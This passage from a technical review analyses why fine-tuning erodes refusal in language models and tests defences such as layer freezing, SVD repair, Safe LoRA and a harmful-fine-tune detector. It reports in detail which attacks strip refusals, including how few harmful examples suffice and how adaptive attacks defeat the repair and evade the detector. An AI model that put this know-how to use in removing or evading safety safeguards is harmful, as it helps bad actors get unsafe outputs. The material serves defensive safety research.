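Springer and colleagues tested whether curvature is concentrated in a few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, randomly projected them to 4,096 dimensions, and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix fell off steeply. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero, and only the decline among the first 100 is evidence that curvature is concentrated.

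They also computed an overlap score by putting the actual weight change into the Fisher formula. With full fine-tuning, harmful datasets and datasets of bad financial or medical advice scored higher than ordinary harmless ones. The score did not clearly separate a set of instructions chosen for its ability to damage safety from the ordinary ones, and for LoRA it showed no clear relation to harm. The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the fine-tuned weights. The score also can't show how the weights got there, because a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start would produce a high score too.

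Guo and colleagues measured curvature in a chat model as they gave it further safety training on 10,000 requests paired with refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 everyday instructions. The safety training reduced the largest curvature about 100-fold in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in one MLP matrix of the last layer. In a similar experiment on science questions, the rise was only 1.2-fold. They concluded that harmless training disrupts a late pathway that turns the recognition of harm into a refusal.

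These changes may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and that gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the gradient with respect to the refusal's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. When p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the squared gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, which is also a 100-fold change. If harmless training then makes refusals less likely for any reason, the measured curvature will rise again.

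In the study's patching experiment, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models in how strongly they favoured refusal words over compliant ones. This result is also less informative than it looks, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore nearly any behaviour.

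Much of what a model needs to refuse evidently survived fine-tuning on harmless data, as it does after harmful fine-tuning. Starting the reply with a fixed apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained with 256. Retraining on ten safety examples lowered attack success to 0%.

Guo and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that harmless datasets contain a few unusual examples that push the model in the same direction as harmful data. When they fine-tuned on the 100 instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples, attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random instructions. Across three versions of the model and two selection methods, the examples selected as safest always produced at least 52% attack success, and in one case they did more damage than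 random ones. The choice of examples affects how much safety is lost, but avoiding the worst ones doesn't prevent the loss.

### A pull towards earlier training

The model's training history may also make harmless updates differ from random ones. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that large early phases of training establish a dominant pattern of behaviour and that safety training moves the model only a short way from it. Later training, even on unrelated data, then tends to move the model partway back.

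The study defines a reversion direction in activation space, which points from the aligned model towards an earlier stage of training, and measures how closely the drift during fine-tuning follows it. The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 by step 20, so the reversion direction accounted for about 18% of the drift's squared length at first and 42% by step 20. In all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions.

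Comparison with random directions is a weak test, because a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Two unrelated changes can have a high cosine similarity if both affect the directions that vary most. The study's intervention is stronger evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered harmfulness after fine-tuning from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on how well the model learned its task. Movement along that direction therefore seems to contribute to the harm.

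However, the block not only stopped the drift but also moved the model somewhat away from its earlier state. At step 100, the cosine was −0.21 with the block and 0.65 without it. Some of the benefit may have come from this movement away. Blocking another direction in which activations vary equally strongly would show how much the link to earlier training matters. The paper doesn't claim that the reversion direction is the only one relevant to safety, or that anyone has observed the dominant pattern directly.

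The older idea of elasticity offers a reason why models would revert. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They consider a model trained on a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

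$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where Δ is the loss of fit. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast.

The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data. The sizes of the earlier datasets can therefore matter only through their effect on the weights. Taken literally, the formula for the pooled data also implies that the model would be hardly aligned even before fine-tuning, because safety examples would make up only about one part in a thousand of the data it imitates.

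Ji and colleagues' experiments support a weaker claim. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones to move them back, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones to move them forward. Training loss was lower for moving back in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

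Ji and colleagues also trained models on up to 10,000 safe examples and then on unsafe ones. The models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast loss to the model's distance from its pretrained state, but a model that starts out safer also has more safety to lose, which may partly explain the result. The result also doesn't fit the spring comparison, in which more safety data should make a stiffer spring and so slow the loss. Because the later data was unsafe, the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

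Harmless datasets of the same size weaken safety by different amounts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some examples make the model revert further toward its behavior before alignment than others, and that the effect is strongest for examples whose answers the aligned model assigns the lowest probability.

### Why uniform refusals may be easier to lose

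Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the loss of safety through the probabilities of a model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text and lowers that of whatever else the model would have written. In the simplest case, with a single token and a single prompt, the change in the probability S of a safe answer is proportional to

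$$S(1-S)\Bigl[\underbrace{(1-S)\sum_j q_j^2 - S\sum_i r_i^2}_{\text{rebound}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i r_i - \sum_j p_j q_j}_{\text{drive}}\Bigr]$$

Here r gives the relative probabilities among the safe answers, q among the unsafe answers, and p among the answers in the training data. The drive depends on whether the training data looks more like the safe answers or the unsafe ones, while the rebound depends only on the model's current answers.

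Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 1, or about −0.90. If it refuses in ten equally likely ways, the rebound is 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 0.1, or about −0.09. Fine-tuning therefore pushes uniform refusals down about ten times as strongly as varied ones, unless the training data contains similar answers that offset the push.

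Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful examples or everyday instructions. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on more uniform answers lost their safety faster with both kinds of data.

The result supports the theory, but it could exaggerate how much safety harmless data removes in general. The everyday instructions came from the dataset that Huang and colleagues had used to teach these models to follow instructions before their safety training. Training on familiar data again might reverse safety training more easily than training on new harmless data would. This doesn't explain the differences between the models, because they all had the same preparation.

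With many prompts, the formula also needs a term for how much a training step on one prompt changes the answers to another. Without that influence, training on cooking recipes would not change how the model answers requests for weapons. Huang and colleagues assume that the pattern of influence stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. They couldn't measure this pattern at this scale, so they present the experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as direct measurements of the two forces.

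They also found that reversion can restore a model's old behaviour without restoring its old state. They gave Gemma 2 2B different amounts of safety training and then reversed it until the model was no safer than at the start. Before the safety training, the model's average log-probability per token on the original safety data was −1.38. After the reversal, it was −1.15 for the model with the least safety training and −1.04 for the one with the most. Models that had received more safety training the first time also relearned safe answers faster.

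### How activations can revert while weights do not

A return towards earlier activations seems to conflict with the finding that harmful updates are nearly at right angles to the alignment update. It doesn't, even if harmless updates are equally perpendicular. As in the earlier two-by-two example, a later update can cancel an earlier one for a given request although their cosine is 0. For two rank-one updates, which each respond to one input direction v and write to one output direction u, the cosine is

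$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(u_1, u_2)\,\cos(v_1, v_2)$$

Two updates that write in largely opposite directions can therefore look unrelated if they respond to different inputs. For example, if their output cosine were −0.65 and their input cosine were 0.001, the cosine between the updates would be only −0.00065.

Activations also accumulate changes from many layers. If each of 30 layers adds a small amount in the reversion direction, the total may be large even though no single matrix has changed noticeably.

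### Experiments that would separate the theories

Existing results already give some reason to doubt the curvature theory, which requires the first fine-tuning step to avoid directions that reduce safety. After one update, the cosine with the reversion direction is 0.43, which suggests that the first step is already harmful if that direction matters for refusal. This measurement and the theory would be compatible if moving along the reversion direction changed refusals only slightly at first. Researchers could check by recording the log-probability of refusals after every early update. If curvature is responsible, the safety loss should grow about 16-fold when training time doubles. If the initial gradient already points towards lower safety, the increase should be closer to fourfold.

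This test would not distinguish reversion from other ways a model can lose its refusals, because an ordinary model complies whether it returns to its base behavior or simply stops refusing. Researchers could separate the two by pretraining a small model to respond to harmful requests in a distinctive but harmless way, such as changing the subject to the weather. They would then train it to refuse, independently varying the number of safety examples and the variety of refusals, and fine-tune it on harmless data new to it.

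| Theory | What should determine how fast refusals disappear | What the model should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | The measured coupling between the harmless task and the sensitive directions | No particular prediction |
| Reversion direction | How far the activations move back towards the earlier model | Talk about the weather |
| Elasticity | The size of the safety dataset relative to the pretraining data | Talk about the weather |
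| Distribution-based | How uniform the refusals are | Depends on the remaining answers and the new data |

The experiment would need models that refuse equally often before training on harmless data, since a model that starts out safer could appear to have more durable safety training. It would also need to be repeated at several learning rates, to check that the result is not just general damage from aggressive training.

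More than one theory could be right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on the model, such as elasticity, from those based on the data, such as its similarity to the safety examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, combine the two in a theory where the loss of safety depends on the similarity of the datasets, the overlap between their contexts and the shape of the alignment loss. The difference between Qwen and Llama on the same 100 mathematics problems also suggests that both the model and the data matter. A developer therefore has to test a harmless dataset on each new model, even if it left another model's refusals intact.

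## Whether freezing the located parts protects refusal

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service controls the training run, so it can freeze the parts that refusal depends on and let customers train the rest, without having to predict which weights an attack will change. This directly tests whether finding those parts helps protect them. Freezing can preserve refusal when the training data is harmless or contains a handful of harmful examples, but with 100 harmful examples, almost every freeze researchers have tried has failed.

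### Freezing the weights that refusal needs

In 2024, Wei and colleagues tried to protect refusal by freezing the weights they had ranked as most important for it. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and froze more of the top-ranked weights from run to run. The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
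|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With ten fine-tuning examples, freezing two thirds of the model more than halved attack success. With 100 examples, the difference was only five requests, which could be chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

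The attack could also have succeeded without new routes, because the unfrozen third of the model still contains about 2.2 billion weights, and many of them probably affect refusal a little. If a score depends equally on every weight, the earlier calculation shows that freezing 67% of them makes the shortest attack only 74% longer. The frozen weights were the most important ones, so the real increase is presumably larger, but 100 examples were evidently enough to overcome it.

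The table has no comparison with freezing the same number of random weights, so the benefit at ten examples may come from restricting training in general. The attack success rates are also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues got 94% by pattern matching. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, their judge gave only 16.1% of replies the top harmfulness score. The two teams used different requests and training settings, but many of the replies counted in the 94% may have been harmless.

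### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) froze whole layers in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They identified a short run of layers near the middle of a model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They first compared how the model's internal vectors change from layer to layer, then found the exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and using mistaken refusals of harmless requests as a signal. In Llama 3 8B, the safety layers are 6 to 12 of 32, counting from 0. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did, with no loss of performance on the new task.

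Those tests trained models on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Neither kind of data is directly aimed at making the model answer harmful requests that contain no trigger.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) report a similar success with smaller units. They argue that safety training teaches a model little more than to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, so a few components could be enough to carry out that choice. When they froze certain safety-critical components, the model stayed safe while it learned new tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal by keeping safety neurons separate from those that general abilities rely on.

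These results are useful to a company whose customers have no bad intent, but they don't show what happens when the training data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

### What an attack leaves intact

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing against such data. Before freezing any layers, they examined what remained intact in their six models after LoRA training on 100 harmful examples.

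Linear classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts from the original model's activations were then applied to the attacked model. With four depths in each model and three training runs per model, this gave 72 tests. The probability that a harmful prompt scored above a harmless one was between 0.750 and 0.995. In 67 tests, it was higher than for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

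The classifiers' decisions were much worse than their rankings. Each classifier labels a prompt harmful if its score is above a fixed threshold, and in 49 of the 72 tests these labels were right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This can happen if fine-tuning shifts all the scores together. Suppose the threshold is 0, two harmful prompts score 1 and 2, and two harmless ones score −2 and −1. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still score highest, at −2 and −1, but the classifier now labels all four harmless. The data fit this explanation well. The further the scores had moved, the less accurate the old threshold was, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

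Lee and colleagues recovered some of the classifier's accuracy by using harmless prompts alone to reset its threshold, so that about 5% of those prompts would count as harmful. Average accuracy on new prompts in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 60% to 71%. A company might therefore still detect some harmful requests from an attacked model's activations, but detecting them doesn't make the model refuse them. A shift in the classifier's scores also doesn't prove that the model's own refusals failed for the same reason.

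### Freezing up to the depth where refusal returns

Lee and colleagues used the patching experiment described earlier to decide which layers to freeze. They defined the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching in the original model's residual stream restored at least half as many refusals as patching the last layer did. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching at layer 12 made the model refuse at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching at layer 15 made it refuse 77% to 91%.

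The transition came about halfway up the network in four of the models, 65% of the way up in Qwen 2.5 14B and 81% in Yi 1.5 9B. Its position was reproducible for a given model and attack, but depended on both. In all six models, the transition was further up after 100 harmful examples than after the smallest number that worked, although its average position didn't change between 50 and 100 examples.

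The number of refusals the patch restores also depends partly on the request. When Lee and colleagues copied in the stream from a different harmful prompt, patching Llama's middle layers restored only about half as many refusals. The stream at that depth therefore carries some information about the particular request as well as a general sign of harm.

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to roughly the transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The attacker knew which layers were frozen but used this knowledge only to train the others. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The table gives ranges over three training runs.

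| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack with freeze | Unsafe replies, no freeze | Unsafe replies, freeze | Unsafe replies, other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
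| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The freeze did not preserve refusals in any model, but it did make the attack less harmful by the judge's ratings. Freezing the other end had little such effect except in Qwen. Across the six models, the share of replies that the judge rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these replies were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. The freeze protected OLMo 2 13B substantially, even though the model hardly ever refused in the usual words, but it protected Llama very little.

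Freezing also failed without LoRA. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with full fine-tuning, the model refused at most 1% of requests, with or without the freeze.

They also tested the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for Llama 3 8B, Llama 2-Chat 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with these layers frozen, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, compared with at least 93% before the fine-tuning. Gemma refused the most, at 12% to 19%, but it still refused 4% to 15% when an equally wide group of other layers was frozen instead. Freezing the published layers gave no clear advantage over freezing other layers in the other three models either.

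This shows that layers can be important for recognising malicious requests even if freezing them doesn't protect refusal well against harmful training. It doesn't contradict the original results, which came from different training data.

### Which layers the attack uses instead

To find out how the attack succeeded, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on models they had attacked while some layers were frozen. The table shows the transition depths for Llama 3.1 8B, again after 100 harmful examples.

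| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this pattern follows from freezing itself. The frozen layers are identical in the original and attacked models, so patching them changes nothing and the transition must lie above them. How far above had to be measured. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the transition where it was, while freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the last frozen layer.

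No other model showed such a large jump. The transition was two layers above the boundary in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 7B, two or three layers above it in OLMo 2 13B, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. Still, patching the first unfrozen layer restored well under half of the refusals in every model, so the attack never worked through that layer alone.

Patching in the opposite direction gave similar results. Lee and colleagues took the stream from the Llama model they had attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen and copied it into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusals from at least 93% to zero. Copying from a model given similar but harmless fine-tuning left refusals at 70% to 85%, so most of the loss came from the harmful training.

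Patching was a poor guide to defence because it identified only the layers through which one attack had worked, and another attack could work through different layers. The unrestricted attack had also changed Llama's upper layers, but those changes alone did not stop refusal, because the model refused again when its upper layers received the original model's residual stream from layer 15. When the attacker could change only the upper layers, training produced different changes there that did stop refusal.

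The way layers add to the residual stream makes this easy. Let r̂ be the refusal direction, h_b the stream after the last frozen layer b, and u_ℓ what each later layer adds. At the final layer L, the strength of the refusal signal is

$$\hat r \cdot h_L = \hat r \cdot h_b + \sum_{\ell=b+1}^{L} \hat r \cdot u_\ell$$

Freezing the early layers protects only the first term. Suppose this term is 2 for a harmful request, the later layers normally add nothing, and the model refuses when the total is above 1. An attack needs to lower the total by 1. If Llama's layers 0 to 17 are frozen, the 14 remaining layers can do this by subtracting only about 0.07 each.

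Lee and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone was enough to stop refusal in unattacked models. The refusal signal evidently has to persist to the end of the network, so any unfrozen layer along the way could cancel it. An attacker who can change only the earliest layers can instead alter the input to the frozen layers.

Restricting the attack also didn't make it larger overall. When only Llama's last four layers could change, the update to each matrix was 1.57 times as large as in the unrestricted attack, but far fewer matrices changed, so the total length of the update was 0.55 times as large. In the earlier three-weight model, freezing weights could only lengthen the shortest attack. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't minimize the length of the update, so the change can be much larger than necessary, and the size of an unrestricted attack is a poor guide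 to how much room a defender has to leave.

### How few layers are enough

Lee and colleagues next tried leaving only four layers unfrozen. When these were the first four, the attack reduced refusals to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and the judge rated 50% to 95% of replies unsafe. This suggests that freezing only middle layers would not protect refusal, since it leaves the first four open to attack.

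The last four layers were enough to remove most refusals in five models, but not always enough to produce harmful answers. In Tulu 3, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen, the judge rated at most 28% of the replies unsafe. OLMo 2 13B still refused 57% to 69% of requests.

The two OLMo models resisted the attack better as more layers were frozen. After an attack that could train only the last two layers, OLMo 2 7B refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests and OLMo 2 13B refused 71% to 78%. When only the last layer could be trained, the 7B model refused 66% to 73% and the 13B model refused 90% to 96%, and the judge found no unsafe replies from the 13B model. The other four models refused at most 13% of requests even when only the last layer could be trained. But the judge rated at most 3% of Qwen's replies unsafe, compared with 45% to 62% of Llama's.

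In both OLMo models, leaving the first layers trainable instead of the last ones protected refusal less, so the benefit doesn't depend only on how many weights are frozen. The study doesn't explain why OLMo differs from the rest. A company couldn't easily freeze all but one layer, because that would presumably limit what a legitimate customer could train the model to do.

### Small amounts of harmful data

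Freezing works much better when there are few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested each model with close to the minimum number of examples needed for a successful attack. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models still refused.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Frozen up to transition depth | Same number frozen at other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
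| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama and OLMo 2 7B, freezing the located layers preserved nearly all refusals, and the position of the frozen layers clearly mattered. In Yi, freezing layers at the other end of the model worked almost as well, so the benefit there may come from training fewer weights. OLMo 2 13B isn't in the table because the unrestricted attacks with five and ten examples failed on it.

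The protection in Llama held at ten examples but had failed by 25. Freezing more than half of the layers therefore raised the number of examples an attacker needs, but to no more than 25, which take almost no effort to obtain.

Freezing the layers could still help prevent accidental loss of refusal. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples of a legitimate task, replacing some of them with harmful ones. When 5% were harmful, the model with frozen layers refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 10% without the freeze and 2% to 6% when layers at the other end of the model were frozen instead. A judge rated 8% to 16% of its replies unsafe, compared with 78% to 94% without the freeze. The model also learned most of the task. Its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without the freeze.

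When 15% of the data was harmful, refusals fell to between 8% and 14% despite the freeze, and at 35% they almost vanished. An attacker who chooses the data mixture can therefore easily get past the defence.

These experiments don't show that freezing makes 5% contamination safe in general. Each used 100 examples in total, so 5% meant five harmful ones. A customer with 10,000 examples and the same contamination rate would have 500. The larger amount of harmless data might dilute their effect, or they might break refusal as quickly as they would alone. Because the total was always 100, the results don't show whether the percentage or the number of harmful examples matters.

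### Removing the largest part of the update

A developer with the original and attacked weights can also try to repair the model after training, without knowing the attacker's data. Lee and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the attacked ones, split the change in each matrix with singular value decomposition, and removed the two largest components.

This worked well at first. In four models given short fine-tunes that changed only the attention matrices, it restored refusals to between 76% and 100% wherever an attack had succeeded. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%. The repaired models also refused most requests from two other harmful test sets and hardly any harmless requests.

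The comparison with random directions overstates how precisely the method located the damage. In the Llama fine-tunes for which Lee and colleagues report the figure, the two largest components held about two thirds of the update's energy, so removing them reverses far more of the training than removing two random directions. The result shows that the repair works, but not that those two directions are specially connected to refusal.

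Changes to the training weakened the repair in Llama 3.1 8B, even though they were not meant to evade it. The repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only fine-tune, 74% when the fine-tune also changed the MLP matrices, and 35% when the training was also longer.

Updates don't spread over more directions as training goes on, so this can't explain why longer training has such a large effect. The energy in the two largest components actually rose. But the whole update also grew, and so did the part that remained after the repair. If the update has length N and the two largest components hold a share s of its energy, the remainder has length

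$$N\sqrt{1-s}$$

The next table applies this to the average figures for each matrix.

| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | Shortest training | Intermediate training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of update | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Energy in two largest components | 50% | 59% | 61% |
| Length of remainder (calculated) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Refusals after repair | 85% | 71% | 34% |

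After the longest training, the remainder of the update was about twice as long as the entire update from the shortest training, and that shorter update was enough to remove refusal by itself. A repair that removes a fixed number of components can therefore leave a large attack in place even if it removes most of the update's energy.

Lee and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on the same model, using fine-tuning designed to defeat the repair. After the repair, the model still refused no requests and gave unsafe replies to 94% to 98% of them. Another attack design was much less effective. It failed to remove refusals in one of three runs, and in the other two the repair restored the refusal rate to between 72% and 94%.

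Removing more components can restore refusal. With four removed, Llama again refused at least 98% of harmful requests in nine runs on mixtures of harmful and legitimate data. But the number needed varied between runs, and nothing Lee and colleagues tested in the singular values predicted it. When they removed just enough components to restore refusal, the models kept 98% of their improvement on the legitimate task as measured by the probability of correct answers, but only 28% as measured by how closely their own answers matched the reference wording.

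### Five checks on a defence

Lee and colleagues draw five requirements from these failures for anyone who wants to turn a localisation into a defence:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows about it.
2. Report the range of attacks over which it works, including where it fails.
3. Measure its effect on harmless requests.
4. Compare it with an intervention of the same size that doesn't use the localisation.
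5. Give the defender something to observe that indicates when it has failed.

An attempt to add the original refusal direction back into the activations of attacked models showed why harmless requests also need to be tested. In Qwen, the best version restored refusals to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. In Llama, the method never raised refusals above 37%. Refusal in Llama evidently needs more than one restored direction, so the calculation with a single refusal signal is a simplification. In OLMo 2 13B, however, restoring one direction of the difference between the two models' activations brought back 89% to 100% of the refusals that copying the whole stream restored.

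Methods that filter a fine-tuning update through the alignment update also need to be compared with an intervention of equal size. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Safe LoRA that kept only 8% to 17% of the update's length. Against two ordinary attacks on Llama, it restored refusals to 88–96% and 80–94%. Shrinking the update to the same length without changing its direction restored refusals to only 48–78% and 28–70%, so the alignment update helped against these attacks. Against both adaptive attacks, however, shrinking worked as well as filtering. The AsFT experiments lacked this control, so they could not show whether the alignment update helped.

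Lee and colleagues built a detector to warn of harmful fine-tuning, but it flagged only three of the 14 harmful fine-tunes on which the repair had failed. They had calibrated it on the singular values of 75 harmless Llama fine-tunes, allowing about 5% false alarms. All three flagged fine-tunes came from the adaptive attacker who had defeated the repair completely. Ten of the 11 that the detector missed were ordinary attacks whose singular values looked like those of harmless training.

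The evidence that layer freezing can fail covers six models from four families at their measured depths, plus four models with published safety layers, while the adaptive attacks on the repair and the detector cover only Llama 3.1 8B. All the attacks used supervised fine-tuning on at most 100 examples from the same harmful dataset. One successful attack is enough to show that freezing can fail, so these limits hardly weaken that finding. They matter more for the cases where freezing worked, because a larger dataset or a different training objective might undo refusal in those cases too.

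Lee and colleagues froze contiguous layers and trained on harmful data, while Wei and colleagues froze scattered weights and trained on harmless data. A missing experiment would freeze the individual weights that refusal depends on, train the rest on harmful examples, and compare the result with freezing an equal number of random weights.

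## Defences that do not depend on one protected place

Freezing fails against enough harmful data because the weights that can still change take over. Other defences leave more of the weights free. Some restrict the update as a whole, some restrict what the model computes when it reads a harmful request, and some try to make refusal hard to remove by any route. How much a defence has to withstand depends on who is training the model:

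- In accidental damage, a customer trains on harmless data and nobody wants to remove refusals.
- When a provider runs the training, an attacker can supply harmful data, but the provider can add a penalty or edit the result.
- When an attacker holds the weights, they can drop any penalty, undo any edit and try as often as they like.

Layer freezing and AsFT work only if the provider controls the training. LoX changes the weights before that training, so a developer could also use it on a model for public release.

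### Filtering the finished update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed editing a LoRA update after training, using the alignment update V of each weight matrix as a filter. They define two versions of the filter:

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

The first version is a true projection, which keeps the part of an output that V can produce and deletes the rest. If V is square and has full rank, it deletes nothing, as with AsFT's formula. Hsu and colleagues present the second version as a faster approximation and use it by default, but it also rescales the part it keeps. Suppose that V has rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). Then C multiplies the first output by 0.285 and the second by 0.032. A fine-tuning update that would have added (1, 1) to the output now adds (0.285, 0.032), a fifth as long. The true projection would have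 left it at (1, 1). If V were ten times as large, C would multiply the first output by 2.85 and enlarge the update. In practice Safe LoRA therefore mostly shrinks updates, and it shrinks them most in the directions that alignment changed least.

The method filters a matrix only if the cosine between its original and filtered updates falls below a threshold. In one test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples and filtered every adapted matrix. Attack success fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, its level before fine-tuning. But the model learned nothing worth keeping from this data, so deleting the whole update would have worked as well. In a more informative test, they mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and filtered about 11% of the adapted matrices. Attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, still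 above its pre-fine-tuning score of 34.

The main experiments by Hsu and colleagues don't compare the filter with simply shrinking the update by the same amount. Lee and colleagues later made that comparison and found that the filter worked better than shrinking against ordinary attacks but not against adaptive ones. Hsu and colleagues had warned that an attacker who knew the method might bypass it.

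Safe LoRA can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. The table gives attack success, measured by pattern matching, and then the score on an instruction-following test.

| Treatment | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% / 73.6 | 2.5% / 76.5 |
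| Fine-tuned, no defence | 60.6% / 83.0 | 48.9% / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% / 80.9 | 4.0% / 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2 | 1.4% / 85.8 |

The threshold may explain why Safe LoRA worked on one model and not the other. When C scales all output directions about equally, the cosine is close to 1 and the method leaves the matrix unchanged, however harmful the data. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried the lower threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues had used for the dialogue test, and it triggered the filter in very few matrices. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a search over thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 on four model families. A provider who doesn't know what a customer's data contains would have to choose the threshold by testing the fine-tuned model on harmful requests.

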